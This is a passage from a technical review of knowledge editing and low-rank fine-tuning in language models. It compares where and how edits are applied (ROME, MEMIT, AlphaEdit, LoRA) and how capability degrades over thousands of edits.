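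Next they made 3,000 edits at each chosen location, using three sets of facts. Edit success was at least 98.8% in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Capability fell by at most 0.4 points in LLaMA3-8B and didn't fall at all in Qwen, but Mistral lost between 2.1 and 3.4 points. These results may slightly understate the loss of capability, since they had also used three of the five capability tests to choose the locations.

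### Full fine-tuning and several layers

Yang, Tang and colleagues left multi-layer and full fine-tuning out of the search because both performed poorly and disrupted general capabilities. An appendix does compare full fine-tuning with their method on 3,000 ZsRE edits, using the same training library for both:

| Model | Capability before editing | After full fine-tuning | After training one location | Paraphrases, full (%) | Paraphrases, one location (%) |
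|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 57.26 | 40.44 | 56.03 | 87.57 | 79.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.82 | 16.07 | 41.38 | 87.40 | 71.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.52 | 59.05 | 60.83 | 84.73 | 75.67 |

The paper describes the loss of capability as catastrophic, which fits the results for LLaMA and Mistral. Qwen lost no capability on this set of facts and five points on another, and it succeeded more often on paraphrases with full fine-tuning. The case for training only one location is therefore strong for LLaMA and Mistral but weaker for Qwen. The paper reports no numbers for multi-layer fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether training two or three layers would do nearly as much damage as training all of them.

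### Edits that fail after irrelevant text

CounterFact, one of the three sets of facts, comes close to testing an edit on shifted inputs because its "paraphrases" put irrelevant text before the original prompt. For example, an unrelated name and a stray number might come before a question about which sport Dave Winfield plays. After 3,000 edits at layer 6, Qwen gave the new answer to 99.73% of the original prompts but only 11.77% of those with added text.

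Layer 6 lies in the range where ZsRE paraphrases worked best, so an early layer doesn't guarantee a robust edit. Two changes to the training made edits much more robust at the same layer. When Yang, Tang and colleagues added five random openings to each edit, success on the altered prompts rose to 44.90%, with almost no change in capability. Training the same matrix with a different software library raised it to 41.80% without any added openings. They think this is because the library averages the loss over tokens instead of over examples.

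### Larger models and 100,000 edits

Searching every location in a very large model would take too much computation, so Yang, Tang and colleagues tried two shortcuts on Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. They either reused layer 6 or picked the layer at the same relative depth, which is layer 19 in the 80-layer model. With 1,000 edits, success stayed above 98% with both shortcuts at every model size. The two shortcuts did about equally well at 14 billion parameters, and relative depth did better at 32 billion.

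They also made 100,000 ZsRE edits in the 72-billion-parameter model. Edit success was 99.80% and success on paraphrases was 57.60%, while capability fell from 64.84 to 62.54. In LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, edit success and capability also held up at 100,000 edits, but success on paraphrases fell as the number of edits grew.

Other work has since used the method as a baseline. *KLOD* (2026) keeps that method's layer, module, batch size and learning rate and changes only the training objective, so the effect of the objective isn't confused with the effect of the location.

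### The same layer for every fact

If facts sit in different layers, choosing a layer for each fact should beat using one layer for all. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much there is to gain. They used R-ROME, a more stable variant of ROME, to edit every fact at every layer of three models. Then they compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that did best on average, which they call a golden layer. The table gives edit success for some of their 15 combinations of model and dataset:

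| Model and dataset | Best layer for each fact (%) | Best single layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 89.0 | 82.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ZsRE | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| Gemma3-12B, ZsRE | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| Gemma3-12B, WikiBio | 93.0 | 85.4 |

In most cases a single layer came close. The gap was largest on WikiBio, which has much longer texts, but even there the best single layer did far better than the one chosen by tracing (68.9% for GPT-2 XL and 68.2% for Gemma3-12B). The middle column is also an upper limit that no editor could reach in practice, because each fact's layer was chosen after the results were known.

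Golden layers found using a tenth of a dataset worked nearly as well on the rest, and often on other datasets too. Their location differed across the three networks. Someone editing a model might therefore search for the layer once per model instead of once per fact.

To avoid even that search, Datta and colleagues propose a score based on gradients. For each fact *i* in a small sample, they compute the gradient of the loss on the old answer and on the new one, and multiply the two within each layer *l*:

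score of layer *l* = Σᵢ g_l(old answer *i*) · g_l(new answer *i*)

They edit the layer with the highest total. This takes one-thirtieth to one-sixtieth of the time of trying every layer.

The formula itself is harder to justify than the results it produces. When the product is positive, a small gradient step toward the new answer also makes the old answer more likely, though an edit should make it less likely. But both gradients come from the same question, so a large product may simply mean that the layer strongly affects how the model answers that question.

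On GPT-2 XL, the score chose layers with an overall result about 2% better than tracing's, averaged over datasets and editing methods. The advantage over random layers was larger. On ZsRE, the chosen layers raised success on paraphrases by 9 to 22 points, and they also raised edit success in all three models. They did not consistently improve locality, which measures how well the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs survives the edit:

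| Model | Success, random layers (%) | Success, chosen layer (%) | Locality, random layers (%) | Locality, chosen layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 85.39 | 98.51 | 97.01 | 95.43 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 95.76 | 96.25 | 98.85 | 99.27 |
| Gemma3-12B | 81.97 | 95.35 | 79.88 | 77.36 |

In two of the three models, editing random layers preserved unrelated behaviour slightly better than editing golden layers. This may be partly because edits to random layers failed more often, as with RoseLoRA. Datta and colleagues defined golden layers by edit success, so there is no reason to expect that editing them would also preserve unrelated behaviour best.

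### A different set of layers for each edit

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, found nearly the reverse. In their experiments, the choice of layers barely affected edit success but strongly affected the model's answers to unrelated questions.

HiEdit builds on RLEdit, which trains a second network to turn the fine-tuning gradient for a fact into a weight update. RLEdit updates the same group of layers for every edit. HiEdit adds another network that uses the gradients to pick half of that group for each edit. During training, this network's reward is the result with the selected layers minus the result with the whole group, so the reward is positive only when leaving layers out improves the result.

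Wang and colleagues made 8,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, one after another. Specificity is the score on unrelated questions, and retention is the score on the earliest edits.

| Layers updated | Edit success (%) | Specificity (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 36.58 | 38.64 | 38.26 |
| The whole group (RLEdit) | 81.43 | 42.73 | 70.72 |
| A random half, during editing only | 81.00 | 30.32 | 69.72 |
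| A random half, during training and editing | 80.12 | 33.60 | 68.03 |
| HiEdit's half | 82.10 | 48.42 | 75.16 |

HiEdit and the random versions update the same number of layers, so the 15 to 18 point difference in specificity must come from which layers they update. Updating fewer layers did not help when the layers were chosen at random, since both random versions had lower specificity than RLEdit.

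However, specificity measures more than preservation. HiEdit's score is almost ten points higher than the unedited model's, perhaps because the edits also taught the model what form of answer the test expects. HiEdit's advantage also didn't hold in every test. On CounterFact with Gemma-2-9B, it had higher edit success than RLEdit (64.06% vs. 55.51%) but lower specificity (43.59% vs. 46.28%).

HiEdit's choice of layers varied less than its design allows. It picked layer 13 for over 88% of 2,000 facts, while random picking would have chosen that layer for 50%. Facts about music more often went to layers 20 and 24, and facts about diseases to layers 14 and 15, but this comparison used only 32 facts. The high share for layer 13 fits Datta and colleagues' finding that one layer can work for most facts.

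Others choose layers with simpler rules. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) picks the layer whose MLP responds most strongly to the input, then edits that layer and its two neighbours. This rule does not depend on the new answer, and it may favour layers that have large activations for any input. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each MLP raises the probability of the new answer in models that take both pictures and text, and edit the layers with the largest increase. They consider only the second half of the network, although ROME's usual layer in GPT-J is in the first quarter.

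### Layers that don't transfer between models

A layer that works in one model may be a poor choice in another, even when the two are closely related. Park and Jo show this in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Most language models write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. Park and Jo compared two such models with left-to-right models of the same size and depth. In each, they used MEMIT to edit 500 facts in every possible run of four adjacent layers:

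| Model | How it writes | Best four layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | left to right | 1–4 |
| LLaDA-8B | diffusion | 4–7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | left to right | 7–10 |
| Dream-7B | diffusion | 4–7 |

All four ranges are in the early to middle part of the network, so the general region carried over, but Park and Jo report that the exact default layers from earlier work "do not transfer reliably". Dream is the clearest example, because its best layers were earlier than Qwen's even though its training started from Qwen2.5's weights.

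Choosing slightly the wrong layers often lowers edit success only a little. In three more diffusion models, five ranges of layers within the first twelve were tested on 100 facts. Edit success ranged from 89% to 95% in one model, 86% to 96% in another, and 81% to 91% in the third.

Park and Jo compared tracing with these direct tests. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest average tracing effect were also the best to edit (rank correlation 0.98). In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had already faded. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so faulty measurement is unlikely to explain the low correlation in Dream. The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because they asked whether tracing an individual fact predicts where to edit it, while Park and Jo, like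 Meng and colleagues, compared averages over many facts.

The best layer also depends on the editing method and on what the editor wants to maximise. For LLaMA-3-8B, Park and Jo found layers 1 to 4 best with MEMIT, whereas Yang, Tang and colleagues chose layer 22 for fine-tuning. Park and Jo ranked layers by edit success and paraphrases, and left out specificity because the layers that scored highest on it tended to produce edits that were too weak. Yang, Tang and colleagues put general capability first, but their search also found early layers best for paraphrases, so the different goals probably explain part of the disagreement.

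## How the cost grows over many edits

The side effects of edits add up even in a well-chosen layer, and keeping a language model up to date with the news would take thousands of edits. A rank-one update acts in only one direction, but a sum of such updates can act in all of them. In a layer with two inputs and two outputs, for example, one update might change only how the first input affects the first output, and another only how the second input affects the second output. Each has rank one, but their sum has rank two, the highest possible. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, 4,096 edits can reach the same rank as unrestricted training.

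Limiting the size of each edit doesn't guarantee that the total change stays small. A thousand updates, each with norm ‖Δ‖ = 1, add up to a change whose norm is about 32 if they are all at right angles to each other, and 1,000 if they all point the same way.

### How one ROME edit could break a model

Even a single low-rank edit can change the weights a lot. ROME's formula divides by k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, so the update is enormous when that number is tiny. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) independently traced these enormous updates to a mistake in ROME's code.

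ROME is supposed to use a key k̄ averaged over random openings. The code used k̄ in some places, but in others it used k°, the key from the prompt without an opening:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k°)

When the same key is used in both places, the denominator is a kind of squared length and so is always positive, but two different keys can bring it close to zero. In GPT-J, the denominator averaged 12.78 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that broke the model. A single edit could raise GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 69 to about 26,000.

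In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all of these edits concerned a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier context, and its key is very different from the keys of later tokens. Llama models mostly avoided the problem because a special token comes before the text.

The repair is to use k̄ throughout, which kept GPT-2 XL's perplexity below 71 even after the edits that had broken it. But only 5% of those edits now succeeded, because the test prompts still began with the subject and so produced the unusual key. When Yang, Sun and colleagues put a random opening before each test prompt, success rose to 100%, though success on paraphrases reached only 17%.

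The repaired method doesn't stop gradual damage. Gupta and colleagues used it to make 5,000 edits to GPT-J, first making each edit on a fresh copy, then making all of them in a row on one copy. Edit success was above 97% both ways, but the score on similar subjects was 80.6% with fresh copies and 59.5% after the sequence. With the original code, the sequence reduced edit success to 62.4%.

### MEMIT: many edits in one calculation

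ROME requires the layer to give exactly the new value for one new key. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, only asks for a small squared error, and *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two methods. The looser requirement lets one calculation handle a whole batch. If K₀ and V₀ hold the stored keys and values, and K₁ and V₁ the new ones, MEMIT minimises

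‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖²

The solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

As in ROME, C summarises the stored keys. A multiplier, typically 15,000, sets how much they count relative to the new ones.

With a single new key, MEMIT's update has the same direction as ROME's but makes only q/(1 + q) of the intended change, where q = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. In the two-channel example from the section on rewriting, q is 0.28, so MEMIT would make 22% of the change that ROME makes in full. A key that resembles common ones has a small q, so MEMIT protects common inputs partly by making the edit weaker.

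MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, so that no single layer has to change much. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8:

1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector z that would make the model give the new answer if it replaced the model's internal state after layer 8, at the last token of the subject.
2. At layer 3, MEMIT computes the keys and updates the weights to close one sixth of the gap between the current state and z.
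3. It runs the edited model again, because the change affects every later layer, and then updates layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap.
4. It continues in this way up to layer 8, which has to close whatever gap is left.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this with 10,000 false facts from CounterFact in GPT-J:

| Method | Edit success (%) | Success on paraphrases (%) | Similar subjects still correct (%) |
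|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT, one batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Each test only compares the probabilities of two answers, so a ruined model that ranked them arbitrarily would score about 50%, as ROME did. The experiment also predates the repair to ROME's code, and the unrepaired code probably caused part of the failure.

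MEMIT worked well with all 10,000 edits in one batch. Breadth-first fine-tuning, which handled 100,000 edits, also processes the whole set together. Making edits one at a time is harder. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to GPT-J in sequence, and the score on similar subjects fell continuously. However, MEMIT lost only about a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did.

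### AlphaEdit: avoiding the directions in use

MEMIT weighs disturbance of the stored keys against success on the new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to rule that disturbance out. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect stored keys K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and compute C = K₀K₀ᵀ.
2. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are directions at right angles to one another. The eigenvalue of each shows how heavily the stored keys use that direction. Keep only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at most 0.01, as the columns of a matrix U.
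3. Form the projection P = UUᵀ. Multiplying an update Δ by P removes its response to every direction that step 2 discarded.
4. Find the update that best fits the new facts, with penalties on its size and on its effect on K_p, the keys of earlier edits:

minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

The solution again takes one formula:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

In the two-channel example, C has eigenvalue 18 along the common key (1, 1) and 2 along the rare key (1, −1). If the cutoff lies between these eigenvalues, P keeps only the rare direction. This protects the common key completely but disturbs the rare one more than ROME does, so AlphaEdit shifts more of the disturbance onto unusual inputs.

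Fang and colleagues prove that the update leaves the stored outputs unchanged, but the proof requires the remaining eigenvalues to be exactly zero. With a cutoff of 0.01, the guarantee is weaker:

‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ 0.01 × ‖ΔP‖²

This inequality also holds for the sum of many edits, so the possible disturbance grows with the total size of the change. It covers only the Wikipedia keys in K₀, not keys from other kinds of text such as mathematics or code.

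AlphaEdit worked well at the scale of the original tests. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, edit success was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, and the model kept its general capability through 3,000 edits. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed the edit success results, but the score on similar subjects, which the method is meant to leave unchanged, fell sharply in their run, from 89.5% to 69.0% over the 2,000 edits.

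Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. GPT-J's results are harder to interpret because its edit success was 99.8% after 2,000 edits, 48.3% after 5,000 and 97.8% after 10,000. Further editing is unlikely to repair a ruined model, and GPT-J's general capability declined only gradually over the same range, so the result at 5,000 may be an evaluation error, though they leave the question open.

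### Weights that grow with every edit

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* offers an explanation for such collapses. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, an edit replaces the part of W that responds to the key k and leaves the rest alone. The size of the weights after edit n is then

‖W_n‖² = ‖W_(n−1)‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The weights grow whenever the new value is longer than the old one. The old value is Wk, so it tends to get longer as W grows. The new value is the old one plus a correction, so it gets longer too. In Llama-3-8B and GPT-J, the squared length of the new value grew faster than that of the old one, which makes the weights grow roughly exponentially. If each edit added 0.1% to the squared size of the weights, 4,000 edits would multiply it by about 55.

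Limiting the size of each update doesn't necessarily stop this growth, because every new value still starts from an old value that is already too long. The paper's remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling, limits the value itself. Before the series begins, the editor makes 1,000 trial edits on the original model and computes a typical length τ for the new values. Every later value keeps its direction but gets the length τ:

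v_new ← τ · v_new / ‖v_new‖

If the weights have grown so much that the old value is longer than τ, the next edit shrinks them. The fix adds one line of code and didn't noticeably weaken single edits in a test of 1,000.

The next table shows how many CounterFact edits each method applied, one at a time, before collapse. Collapse means the combined score for edit success, paraphrases and similar subjects had fallen to 60 or lower.

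| Model | Method | Collapse without the fix | Collapse with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 4,000 | none in 20,877 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 17,000 | none in 20,877 |

The fix only delayed MEMIT's collapse, so controlling the length of the values isn't enough. Combining the fix with AlphaEdit prevented collapse through the whole dataset. In Llama-3-8B, the earlier methods had lost nearly all general capability within about 4,000 edits, while the combination preserved most of it to the end, though paraphrase recognition declined noticeably. The edits still did a lot of damage, lowering the score on similar subjects from 89.8% to 60.4%.

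The order of the edits also mattered. AlphaEdit's combined score after 1,500 edits was 81.8 in the usual order but 54.7 with the hardest edits first. With the fix, the scores were 86.3 in the usual order and 87.7 with the hardest edits first.

### Collapse that edit tests miss

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* *bad*, found a much earlier collapse. The study made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose MMLU accuracy was 0.6275 before editing. With four answers per question, guessing gives 0.25. These are the results for AlphaEdit:

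| Run | MMLU after 100 edits | MMLU after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Default batches, first order | 0.6250 | 0.2750 |
| Default batches, second order | 0.6300 | 0.2450 |
| Default batches, third order | 0.6325 | 0.5175 |
| Batches of 50 | 0.6175 | 0.2275 |
| Batches of 200 | 0.6250 | 0.5750 |

Larger batches did less damage, which fits MEMIT's good result with a single batch of 10,000 edits. But the 50- and 200-edit batches had only one run each, and reordering the same edits changed the score by up to 27 points. MEMIT's scores varied less, ranging from 0.5725 to 0.6100 after 1,000 edits.

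The implementation also seems to matter. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, AlphaEdit without the fix still had 84.6% edit success in Qwen2.5-7B after 20,877 single edits. Anand used the instruction-tuned version of the model, a different software library and a smaller sample of text to compute C. Any of these might explain why the results differ, so AlphaEdit doesn't have one fixed limit on the number of edits.

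Edit success stayed at 100% even in the runs where MMLU accuracy fell to chance, and the usual test on similar subjects did not reveal the drop either. Anyone who makes a long series of edits therefore needs to test general capability along the way.

### Good and bad evidence

Many language models answer with the help of documents from a search, so they have to decide when to believe a document over their own memory. Anand tested this ability on 174 facts that no edit had touched and that the original model answered confidently and correctly. The model read a question q with a passage c, and the study compared the probabilities of two answers:

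M = log P(other answer | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c)

Some passages matched the model's memory. Others gave the alternative answer as a genuine update, a plain false claim, or a claim with unsupported authority.

After editing, the scores for different facts bunched together. Much of this change doesn't show in the average, because some scores rose while others fell. Bunching isn't necessarily harmful, so Anand also checked whether the strongest preferences were still the most reliable. Anand ranked the decisions by strength of preference, calculated the error rate among the strongest 10%, 20% and so on, and measured the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means that a strong preference is a less reliable sign of a correct decision.

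| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of scores on false claims | Increase in area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mild random noise | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Severe random noise | 0.3725 | 25.97 | – | 0.088 |
| 1,000 edits, cautious LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 edits, MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |

Anand puts most weight on the LoRA run because its MMLU score didn't change. But its perplexity tripled, and random noise that raised perplexity almost as much did nearly as much harm. The MMLU scores are also all multiples of 0.0025, as they would be on a 400-question test, so a real loss of a point or two could go unnoticed. MEMIT is more convincing because it lost little on MMLU and perplexity, yet did more harm to the model's judgement of evidence than noise that cut MMLU accuracy to 0.37.

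The edits also hurt the model's ability to answer questions from retrieved documents. Each search returned a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one, which made the test harder than most real searches. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after the MEMIT edits and to 47.1% after the LoRA edits.

To find out which layer was responsible, Anand saved MEMIT's updates to its five layers and applied them in different combinations. The full update reduced the spread of scores to 0.62. Applying any one layer's update alone gave a spread between 0.97 and 1.03, and leaving out any one layer's update gave a spread between 0.79 and 0.85. No single layer accounts for the effect, so checking the layers one at a time would have missed it. This is partly because MEMIT gives each layer only a share of every edit, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same number of edits in one layer would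 do less harm.

### Does edit success mean that the model has learned the fact?

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) question whether edits work as intended. If they did, damage to the rest of the model might be acceptable. One of their edits changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also tends to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

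The study tested nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer after MEMIT edits. In the last column, the edit used the negated sentence, so a low number is better there too.

| Dataset | Normal test (%) | Negated test (%) | Negated edit, normal test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
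| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

These methods fail partly because they take the key at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Darrieux". In a model that reads from left to right, the state at that token can't depend on the words that follow. The key is therefore the same before "is" and "is not", and the edited layers add the same vectors there in both cases. Only the processing of later words can take account of "not", and the edit doesn't train that processing.

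Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that all nine methods fail on all four datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, the edited models rarely gave the new answer on the negated test, whichever method was used. An unedited model may also handle negation badly and complete "is not" with "French". A fairer test would compare edited facts with facts the model learned in training.

In the other test, the model judges whether the new statement is true or false. After MEMIT edits to CounterFact facts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the new answer 93.4% of the time when completing the sentence, but judged only 37.3% of the new statements correctly. A general tendency to answer "false" could explain part of this gap. Even so, the usual measure of edit success doesn't show that a model can use the new fact in other ways. All nine methods edit at the subject's last token, so the results don't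 show whether fine-tuning has the same weakness.

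## Parameter count, rank and update size as explanations

A constrained edit might preserve robustness because it trains few parameters, has low rank, changes the weights only slightly, or changes them in a direction that most inputs hardly use. These properties often occur together, so it is hard to tell which one matters. The algebra of a single layer shows how they differ, and the largest body of experiments comes from research on LoRA.

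### How far an update can move a layer's output

If an edit adds ΔW to a layer's weights, the layer's output for an input h changes by ΔWh before the nonlinearity. The length of that change has an upper limit:

‖ΔWh‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂‖h‖

Here ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of ΔW. A singular value decomposition expresses any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the numbers σ are the singular values, the vectors u have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and the same holds for the vectors v. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The limit depends on the largest singular value, not on the rank.

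Take a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, and compare two invented updates:

| | Rank-one update | Full-rank update |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,024 | 262,144 |
| Singular values | one of 10 | 512 of 0.1 |
| Largest output change for an input of length 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Typical output change for a random input of length 1 | 0.44 | 0.1 |
| Independent directions in which inputs have no effect on the change | 511 | 0 |

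The rank-one update has 256 times fewer parameters but can move an output 100 times further. Its larger total size explains only part of this difference. Shrinking its singular value to 2.26 makes the sum of squared weight changes the same in both updates. They then move the output equally far on average over random inputs, but the rank-one update can still move it 22.6 times further for the input it affects most, because all of its change is in one direction.

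Low rank offers some protection, since a rank-one update uvᵀ doesn't change the layer's output for any input orthogonal to v. How much this helps depends on where the inputs lie. After a ReLU no entry is negative, so the inputs to the next layer tend to share a component along their mean. If v overlaps with that mean, the update changes the output for nearly every input.

A rank-one update σuvᵀ causes an average squared change of σ²vᵀMv, where M is the average of hhᵀ over the inputs h. Shifted inputs have a different M, so an update can be harmless on ordinary data and damaging on shifted data. In the two-channel example from the section on rewriting, the derived direction caused a total squared disturbance of 3.6, against 10 for the plain direction. If a shift reverses the frequencies, so that the rare key (1, −1) occurs nine times and the common key (1, 1) once, the same update matrix in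 the derived direction causes a disturbance of 0.2² + 9 × 1.8² = 29.2, while the plain direction still causes 10.

Parameter count, rank and update size do not directly give the loss of accuracy, because later layers can amplify or cancel a change. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) analyses a simplified mathematical model of attention with a low-rank change to its weights. The results suggest that forgetting sets in when the norm of the change passes a threshold, and that there is also a threshold in the depth of the network. The size of a change therefore matters even when its rank is low, and a change that is harmless in a shallow network may be harmful in a deep one.

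### LoRA

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns and trains a low-rank addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α is a scale that the user sets. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 16 means training 131,072 numbers, 0.8% of the full matrix's 16.8 million.

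LoRA's update has the same form as direct low-rank editing, which did poorly on corrupted images. The rows of A determine which inputs the update acts on. While A is still close to its random starting values, the update is proportional to −GAᵀA, where G is the accumulated gradient for the full matrix. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe this in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* as compressing the gradient through A and then expanding it again. LoRA therefore starts with random input directions, and it has nothing like rewriting's C to steer it away from common inputs.

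Researchers use LoRA to teach models whole subjects or skills, usually from thousands of examples, so these experiments are much larger than a typical edit. They also measure forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities, mostly on standard tests rather than shifted inputs. But they compare low-rank with unrestricted training far more thoroughly than editing researchers do.

For *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After long training on programming questions and answers, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on these tests, and a rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9%. LoRA models with higher ranks learned more and forgot more.

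"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" is an accurate title for typical low-rank settings, but the results were less clear when LoRA and full fine-tuning had learned the same amount. On programming questions, LoRA needed rank 256 to match full fine-tuning (49.8% against 49.7% on a coding test), and it still forgot less. On mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Biderman and colleagues call it "trivial" that a model which changes less will forget less, and conclude that the trade-off differs between datasets.

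One study measured the weight changes from full fine-tuning, which places no restriction on their rank. In long training on code, explaining 90% of the variance in the weight change took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA update has. This suggests that full fine-tuning doesn't usually find a low-rank solution, though one may exist.

### New directions in the weights

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change the weights differently even when they reach the same accuracy. They compared the ten strongest singular directions of each trained matrix with all the directions of the original. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions almost always resembled original ones. LoRA often added strong new directions that resembled none of the originals, which they call intruder dimensions. This fits the 512-channel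 example, since a low-rank update is confined to a few directions, and one of these can become stronger than most of the directions already in the matrix.

To test whether these directions cause forgetting, they multiplied the singular value of the strongest intruder in each matrix by λ. In a Llama-2 model trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is much better evidence than a correlation, and suggests that part of the update did harm without helping the new task.

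Rank alone did not determine the amount of harm. LoRA generally caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning at equal accuracy, but it caused more when the learning rate was high. Setting the scale α to 8 at every rank gave the same accuracy on the new task as setting it to twice the rank, but caused more intruder dimensions and more forgetting.

LoRA lost its advantage over full fine-tuning when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks in a row. They merged each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task, much as editing methods do with a series of edits, and each task added its own intruder dimensions. At every rank, LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks did worst.

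### Comparing methods at equal edit success

A method can look safe because it is weak, as RoseLoRA did. The same bias affects comparisons between methods that do work, as these invented numbers show:

| Edit | Accuracy on the editing task (%) | Original-task OOD penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Method P, full strength | 90 | −6 |
| Method P, half strength | 75 | −1 |
| Method Q, full strength | 75 | −3 |

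A fair test runs each method at several strengths and compares the damage where their success is equal. For example, method Q appears to do half as much damage as method P at full strength, but method P at half strength is the better choice if 75% accuracy is enough. Testing several strengths takes little compute with weight interpolation.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on BERT, a small language model, trained on four text-classification tasks in a row with five random seeds per method. LoRA had rank 8 and acted on two matrices in each attention module. Average forgetting on the first three tasks was 0.6 percentage points with LoRA and 19.9 with full fine-tuning, but final accuracy over all four tasks was lower with LoRA, at 59.5% against 64.5%.

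Adding the forgetting back to the final average gives the average accuracy just after each task was learned, which is about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always giving the most common label in each validation set would also score about 60%, so the LoRA model may have learned almost nothing. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, whereas Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate suited to full fine-tuning.

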